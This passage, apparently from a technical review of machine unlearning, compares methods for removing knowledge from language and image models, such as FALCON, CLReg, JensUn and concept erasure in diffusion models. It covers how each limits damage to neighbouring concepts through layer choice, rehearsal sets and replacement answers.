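Subtraction came closest to the retrained network overall. Division protected the neighbours by removing too little. Six other variants gave the forget score three, five or seven times as much weight before subtracting, and four of them damaged the neighbours more than the existing method did, so the paper's claim that its approach consistently reduces collateral damage is too strong.

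The differences for the neighbours are also tiny. There were 4,575 neighbours, so 0.31 points is about 14 images and 0.04 points is about two. The existing method damaged the neighbours less than it damaged the retain set as a whole (0.31 compared with 0.49 points), so this experiment had little local damage to prevent. All the neighbours were also in the retraining data. The smaller gap on new images is better evidence for subtraction, although it is not specific to images close to the forget set.

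### Choosing a layer

In language models, a developer can restrict the update to a single layer. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *FALCON*, choose the layer where the activations for the forget and retain sets have the lowest mutual information. Mutual information measures how much one set of values reveals about another:

I(F; R) = H(F) + H(R) − H(F, R).

H(F) and H(R) are the entropies, or amounts of uncertainty, of the two sets of activations, and H(F, R) is their joint entropy. The definition requires paired observations, but separate forget and retain texts have no natural pairing, so the score is best treated as a practical guide. The score was generally lowest in the early layers. In one model, the forget and retain gradients conflicted less in the lowest-scoring layer than in the highest-scoring one.

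FALCON then pushes the forget activations away from their main directions and projects the forget gradient whenever it conflicts with the retain gradient. On the language model Yi-6B-Chat, accuracy on the biology questions in WMDP fell from 65.4 to 27.7 per cent, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 61.8 to 60.3 per cent. RMU left these accuracies at 50.8 and 59.6 per cent. When Hu and colleagues left out the projection, removal was about as strong but MMLU accuracy fell by a further 1.9 points.

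### Separating features during removal

CLReg is the method mentioned earlier that pushes the forget set's features away from the retained ones during removal. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *From Logits to Latents*, add it to existing unlearning methods as an extra loss. For each forget text f, they take a paraphrase f⁺ and a retained text r, and compare the model's activations by cosine similarity s. The extra loss is

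−2τ log σ([s(f, f⁺) − s(f, r)] / τ),

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and τ controls how sharply the loss responds. The loss falls as f becomes more similar to its paraphrase and less similar to the retained text. Tang and Khanna proved that a small step on f's activations reduces its similarity to r if the other activations stay fixed. In a real network, all three depend on the same weights, so the others may move too.

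On TOFU, CLReg improved the measure of general usefulness in all ten combinations of model and method. With SimNPO on an 8-billion-parameter model, the entanglement score fell from 20.2 to 5.9 and usefulness rose from 0.67 to 0.70. Results were less consistent on MUSE, a benchmark that tests the removal of books or news articles. Performance on retained knowledge fell there in five of ten combinations. Moving the forget features away does not delete them, so lower entanglement alone is not evidence of deeper removal.

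CLReg worked best on the last layer, while FALCON favours early ones. These results do not necessarily conflict, because Tang and Khanna tried layers only as far back as the thirteenth from the end. The facts in TOFU also come from recent fine-tuning, whereas FALCON removes knowledge from the original training, so the best location may depend on how the model acquired the knowledge.

### Neighbours left out of training

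A developer cannot list every neighbour of the forget set, so a useful restriction must also protect neighbours that were not used in training. Most of these experiments do not test this. On TOFU, for example, the training examples and the retention test both draw on the same retained authors.

The repair carried over well to the new fish images in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. It carried over less well on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the forget set and the adjacent set differed only in apparent age and whether people wore glasses. Accuracy on new adjacent images there fell from 89.9 to 75.1 per cent. Both tests are partial, because the second stage had trained on other images of the same kind.

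FALCON provides a harder test because its retain set was general Wikipedia text, not material chosen for its closeness to biology or cybersecurity. The small drop in average MMLU accuracy hid much larger losses in related subjects:

| MMLU subject | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 61.9% | 60.3% |
| High-school European history | 75.8% | 78.8% |
| Professional medicine | 67.3% | 58.1% |
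| High-school biology | 77.7% | 67.7% |
| Virology | 47.0% | 31.3% |
| Computer security | 72.0% | 23.0% |

Accuracy on computer security fell to about the level of guessing. Projection against the gradient of general text did not protect this subject, as we would expect if its gradients lay largely outside the protected direction. Hu and colleagues do not give the same breakdown for RMU or for FALCON without projection, so the restrictions may still have reduced the damage. A direct test would leave a whole group of neighbours, such as sharks in the fish experiment, out of training and compare the damage to that group with and without the restriction.

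## Choosing retained examples and replacement answers

Most removal methods also train on some retained examples, which is called rehearsal. The choice of these examples determines which damage rehearsal can repair. Many methods train the model to give a replacement answer for the forgotten examples, and the size of the correction needed depends on that answer.

### Generic and close retain sets

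Suppose a linear model correctly outputs 1 for three inputs: an example to be forgotten (1, 0, 0), its neighbour (0.9, 0.44, 0) and a piece of general text (0, 0, 1). Training on the first example alone until its output is 0 lowers the neighbour's output to 0.1 and leaves the general text's output at 1. Rehearsing the neighbour, which now has a residual of 0.9, repairs the damage. Rehearsing the general text changes nothing, however much similar text the developer adds, because the model's output for it is still correct.

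An experiment in *RA²* also suggests that adding generic text to the retain set does little to preserve accuracy on questions adjacent to the forget set. *RA²* cut the retain set from 500 Wikipedia passages to 25 and repeated them to keep the amount of training the same. MMLU accuracy hardly changed (56.6 and 56.0 per cent), and accuracy on the adjacent questions rose from 41.8 to 51.8 per cent. Results varied irregularly at the sizes in between, so this is not evidence that less text is better.

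*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* tests closeness more directly. It sorts retained questions into 16 tiers by their closeness to each forgotten topic. For the 1986 Challenger disaster, tier 0 covers other facts about the same subject, such as the year of the shuttle's first flight. Higher tiers cover the Columbia disaster, then other accidents and space missions. In one experiment, a small Llama model rehearsed only tiers 1 to 5 while forgetting the disaster. JensUn and JensUn++, two of the methods in the table, train the model to refuse.

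| Method | Tier 0, not rehearsed | Tiers 1–5, new questions | Tiers 6–15, not rehearsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.0% | 36.0% | 47.6% |
| GradDiff | 0.0% | 13.6% | 18.8% |
| NPO | 16.0% | 20.8% | 38.0% |
| RMU | 0.0% | 37.6% | 44.8% |
| JensUn | 0.0% | 36.0% | 43.2% |
| JensUn++ | 0.0% | 32.0% | 43.2% |

RMU, JensUn and JensUn++ did little harm to tiers 1 to 5, but the model could no longer answer any tier 0 question. Rehearsal did not protect knowledge closer to the target than the rehearsed examples. Tier 0 would probably have suffered most even if it had been rehearsed equally, so the missing rehearsal may explain only part of the gap.

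A fuller training set added retained questions from tier 0, ones with the same form as the forgotten questions, and ones that share a word with the topic, such as a question about the depth of Challenger Deep. With GradDiff, average accuracy on all retained questions after removal rose from 23.8 to 45.2 per cent, close to the original model's 51.1. Accuracy also rose with every other method except NPO, where it fell by one point. The fuller set also added new kinds of forget question, so the added retained questions may not account for the whole improvement.

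Even with rehearsal, accuracy on new tier 0 questions fell from 44.0 per cent to 38.7 per cent with JensUn++ and 17.3 per cent with GradDiff after the model had forgotten four topics in turn. Accuracy on tiers 11 to 15, which the model never rehearsed, fell less, from 57.2 per cent to 54.6 per cent with JensUn++ and 47.0 per cent with GradDiff.

A close retain set should also be varied. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) found that a mixture of neighbours balanced forgetting and general performance better than any single type. This fits Chang and Lee's finding that questions can be neighbours in form as well as subject.

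### Rehearsal that re-teaches the target

Rehearsing a close neighbour can bring back the forgotten answer. In the linear example, training on the neighbour alone until its output returns to 1 raises the output for the forgotten example from 0 to 0.81. This is a failure for suppression but acceptable for data removal, since a model retrained from scratch on the neighbour would output 0.9 for the forgotten example.

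A large change to the model's second weight can meet both demands, but it can also damage other neighbours that use that weight, as in the earlier two-weight example.

The examples most similar to the forgotten fact are also the most likely to contain it. *GRACE* (2026), which uses gradients to select examples for unlearning, notes that gradients can show that an example is relevant but not whether to forget or retain it. A passage about the Challenger's crew, for instance, may also mention the cause of the accident. A developer therefore needs to check the content of rehearsal examples as well as their similarity scores.

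Re-teaching can be avoided. After JensUn++ had removed the four topics in turn, the model's answers still revealed none of the tested facts about the first three.

### Adversarial preservation in image generators

A developer may not know in advance which neighbours a removal will damage. Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*, search for them during the removal. Before each update, their method looks for the concept whose output has moved furthest from the original model's. It then reduces

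‖E′(target) − E(neutral prompt)‖² + λ‖E′(affected concept) − E(affected concept)‖²,

where E is the original model's output, E′ is the edited model's, and λ sets the strength of preservation. The first term replaces the target, and the second protects the most affected concept.

The most affected concepts depended on the target. Erasing "garbage truck" harmed "boat", "car" and "bus", while erasing "nudity" harmed "women", "men" and "person". Earlier methods usually preserved a neutral prompt such as "a photo", even though erasure affected these related concepts more. In the garbage truck test, preserving "road" protected other concepts better than preserving an empty prompt, and preserving the concept found by the search worked best.

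Bui and colleagues then erased five of ten object classes from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and used a classifier to check images of all ten. The table also includes their 2025 method, which chooses a different replacement for each target.

| Method | Erased objects no longer recognised | Other objects still recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.0% | 78.0% |
| UCE | 100% | 23.4% |
| Concept Ablation | 98.4% | 44.2% |
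| Adversarial preservation (2024) | 98.6% | 55.2% |
| Adaptive replacement (2025) | 98.1% | 73.6% |

Both methods preserved much more than the earlier ones at almost the same level of erasure. But the ten classes include churches, golf balls and French horns, so this test mostly measures damage to distant concepts.

### Choosing a replacement concept

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) developed their method in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* by comparing replacements. They tested seven replacements for one concept in each of five groups, such as dogs and vehicles, and measured the effect on 25 concepts.

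- A synonym caused the least damage but was also the least effective at erasing the target.
- A closely related concept that was not a synonym gave the best preservation among the effective replacements. An example is replacing an English springer with a Clumber spaniel, another breed of dog.
- An unrelated concept caused about as much damage as an empty prompt.

We would expect this if damage depends on overlap multiplied by the size of the correction. The overlap between English springers and other dogs is the same in each case, but a picture of a Clumber spaniel as the replacement requires a smaller change than an empty prompt does. "Oboe" and "bell cote", which the original model drew poorly, got worse whichever concept was erased, so distance from the target does not explain all the damage.

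The adaptive method searches for a replacement that is sensitive to the removal but produces a different output from the target. A smaller correction can leave more of the target behind. After each method was used to remove nudity, a detector at its most lenient setting found exposed body parts in 5.1 per cent of images for the adaptive method and 3.6 per cent for the 2024 method. At a stricter setting, the figures were 1.5 and 1.7 per cent.

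### Replacement answers for data removal

A related concept or a refusal can be a good replacement answer when the aim is suppression. In one test, none of JensUn++'s answers to forgotten questions were gibberish, compared with 84 per cent of GradDiff's. For data removal, the right replacement is the answer a model retrained without the data would give.

Cong, Song and colleagues (2026) proved in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* a lower limit on the error from suppressing answers that the retained data support. Suppose a retrained model would give such an answer with a probability of 0.3, but the removal method limits the probability to 0.05. The two models then differ by at least 0.25 in total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of answers. Refusals cause the same problem, because a model that nearly always refuses can rarely give the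 answers that the retained data support.

Local Teacher Distillation, Dolgova and Stich's remedy for target mismatch, has five steps:

1. Average the original network's activations for the forgotten images.
2. Select the retained images whose activations have the highest cosine similarity to this average.
3. Train a small teacher network, ResNet-8, on the selected images with their correct labels.
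4. Record the teacher's probabilities for each forgotten image, keeping the three highest and rescaling them to add up to 1. These are the soft labels.
5. Train the original network, ResNet-56, on the retained images with their correct labels and the forgotten images with their soft labels.

A soft label might give a deleted couch image a 50 per cent probability of being a couch, 30 per cent a chair and 20 per cent a bed. To decide how many neighbours to select, Dolgova and Stich take one gradient ascent step on a copy of the model and check how far the loss of accuracy extends. This requires no retrained model.

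The table shows the method's results in the CIFAR-100 experiment where half of the couch images were deleted. Each figure is the average difference from retraining, in percentage points. The figure for all images combines accuracy on deleted, retained and new images with the result of an attack that tries to identify training examples. The figure for couches uses only accuracy.

| Method | Difference, all images | Difference, couches | Running time |
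|---|---|---|---|
| Local Teacher Distillation | 2.4 | 4.9 | 227 seconds |
| Influence unlearning | 6.6 | 21.9 | 30 seconds |
| Gradient ascent | 7.7 | 24.3 | 2 seconds |
| SalUn | 10.6 | 15.0 | 361 seconds |
| Random labels | 12.2 | 12.6 | 154 seconds |
| AMUN (adversarial machine unlearning) | 13.0 | 12.4 | 171 seconds |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 21.2 | 15.0 | 159 seconds |

Retraining took 1,559 seconds. Local Teacher Distillation came closest to retraining's accuracy on both sets of couches, scoring 53.4 per cent on the deleted ones, 6 points above retraining, and 97.4 per cent on the retained ones, about 2 points below it.

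Accuracy on new couches, however, was 43.0 per cent with the teacher, about 7 points lower than with retraining or random labels. So better targets did not eliminate all damage to unseen neighbours in this test.

Dolgova and Stich also trained the teacher on randomly chosen retained images. This teacher classified almost none of the deleted couches correctly, probably because it had trained on too few couches. After unlearning with the teacher's labels, accuracy was only 20.0 per cent on the deleted couches but 97.6 per cent on the retained ones. The choice of neighbours therefore mattered little for the retained couches, perhaps because they were in the retain set and rehearsal alone protected them.

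For language models, Cong and colleagues train two small assistant models, one on the forget set and its retained neighbours and the other on the neighbours alone. When the original model generates text, their method subtracts the first assistant's logits from the original's and adds the second's. Suppose the original model gives an answer a logit of 5. If only the forget set supports that answer, the assistants might give it logits of 3 and 0, which lowers the result to 2. If the neighbours support it equally, both assistants might give it 3, and the result stays at 5.

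The method had the best overall score in five of six main TOFU settings and used one-ninth as many retained examples as methods that use the full retain set. However, the original model's weights do not change, so anyone with access to them can still recover the knowledge.

### Adjusting the removal to each example

A single method or replacement answer may not suit the whole forget set. Zhao and colleagues' RUM (Refined-Unlearning Meta-algorithm) divides the forget set into groups of similar examples and removes the groups one after another. In their tests, they grouped images by how memorized they were, not by entanglement. On CIFAR-10, they left the least memorized group alone, used fine-tuning for the middle group and SalUn for the most memorized.

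The table shows tug-of-war scores, where 1 means that accuracies match those of a retrained model.

| Method | Whole forget set at once | Three random groups | Three memorization groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| SalUn | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| A different choice for each group | – | – | 0.97 |

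Random groups gave no benefit, so the gains came from grouping similar images. On CIFAR-100, gradient ascent with retain training worked best for all three groups, and splitting the set raised its score from 0.86 to 0.92.

Re-teaching explains part of SalUn's improvement. SalUn lowered accuracy on the least memorized images too far, and later steps restored it even though these images were no longer in the training data. This brought the model closer to a retrained model, which classifies most of these images correctly.

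The gains may be smaller in practice. Zhao and colleagues chose the methods using earlier results on the same dataset, and their forget set combined images with the lowest, middle and highest memorization scores. A natural forget set may not contain such distinct groups. Memorization scores also take a lot of computation, although a score based on the model's confidence took less and gave similar gains.

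Liu, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning*, instead adjust the strength of forgetting by entanglement. Their method, EAGLE-PC, compares each forgotten example with the average embedding of the retain set. Its forgetting weight is proportional to

exp(k × exp(−cosine similarity)),

where k controls how much the weights differ. For two examples with similarities of 0.9 and 0.5, the weights are 0.45 and 0.55 when k is 1, and 0.12 and 0.88 when k is 10. The method therefore makes a smaller correction where overlap is higher. The reasoning is that a retrained model would probably still answer a closely related example well.

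The average can miss a close match. If only one of the 3,800 questions in a retain set is a near-duplicate of a forgotten question, that match hardly changes the average. The forgotten question may then get a high weight even though a retrained model could answer it.

The second part of EAGLE-PC, the proxy constraint, limits how far forgetting goes. For each question to be forgotten, a language model writes a plausible wrong answer, called the proxy answer, guided by examples of how an uninformed model answers. For a fictitious author known for French literature, the proxy answer was science fiction, while the uninformed model answered alternate history. Liu and colleagues describe a penalty that applies once the loss on the real answer exceeds the loss on the proxy answer, but their pseudocode gives the opposite condition, which would not limit forgetting.

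Combining EAGLE-PC with NPO and retain training gave strong results on TOFU. After a 7-billion-parameter model had forgotten 5 per cent of the authors, forget quality rose from below 0.001 to 0.96, and general usefulness rose from 0.59 to 0.62. Forget quality measures similarity to a retrained model. With gradient ascent, however, it stayed near zero.

The same combination gave mixed results on MUSE. For news articles, the score for retained knowledge rose from 37.5 to 46.4, but the score for forgotten knowledge also rose, from 37.1 to 51.1, compared with 33.1 for retraining. For books, retained knowledge fell from 43.9 to 33.9. When Liu and colleagues tested the two parts separately on TOFU, the forgetting weights alone increased the loss on retained data, while the proxy constraint, which limits forgetting, reduced it when used alone. The constraint therefore seems to protect retained knowledge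 more than the weights do.

### A worked choice

Suppose a developer wants a language model to stop answering questions about a shuttle accident. The retained questions fall into three groups. We can forecast the damage using the linear model with a correction of one unit and no protection.

| Group | Questions | Cosine with the forget set | Squared error per question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
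| Near: other facts about the shuttle | 100 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 81 |
| Middle: other accidents and missions | 400 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 100 |
| Far: general knowledge | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 100 |

The near questions are most at risk individually, but the other two groups account for 71 per cent of the total damage. The developer should therefore rehearse all three groups, with the near group heavily overrepresented. No study has established the best proportions, but a reasonable first attempt would be:

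| Group | Measure before removal | Rehearse | Hold out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Accuracy on every question, gradient similarity and sentence form | 60 questions that do not reveal the forgotten facts | 40 questions, including everything about the shuttle's first flight and its crew's earlier careers |
| Middle | Accuracy for each accident and mission | 100 questions | 300 questions, including everything about one other accident |
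| Far | Accuracy by subject | 100 questions from many subjects | The remaining 9,900 questions |

The rehearsal set should also include questions that have the same form as the forgotten ones but cover other subjects, and some of these questions should be held out for testing. Since the aim is suppression, a refusal is a suitable replacement answer. If the aim were to delete particular articles about the accident, the developer would instead estimate how a model retrained on the remaining text would answer.

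After the removal, the developer should compare accuracy on rehearsed questions, new questions about the same subtopics, and questions about subtopics left out of rehearsal. If accuracy falls only on the omitted subtopics, rehearsal has protected only the subtopics it covered, and the developer can rehearse a wider range or choose a replacement answer that needs a smaller correction. If forgotten answers return during rehearsal, some rehearsed questions may contain or imply them. Adjusting the method in response to held-out results makes those results less independent, so the developer should save one closely related subtopic, such as the crew's earlier careers, for a single final test.
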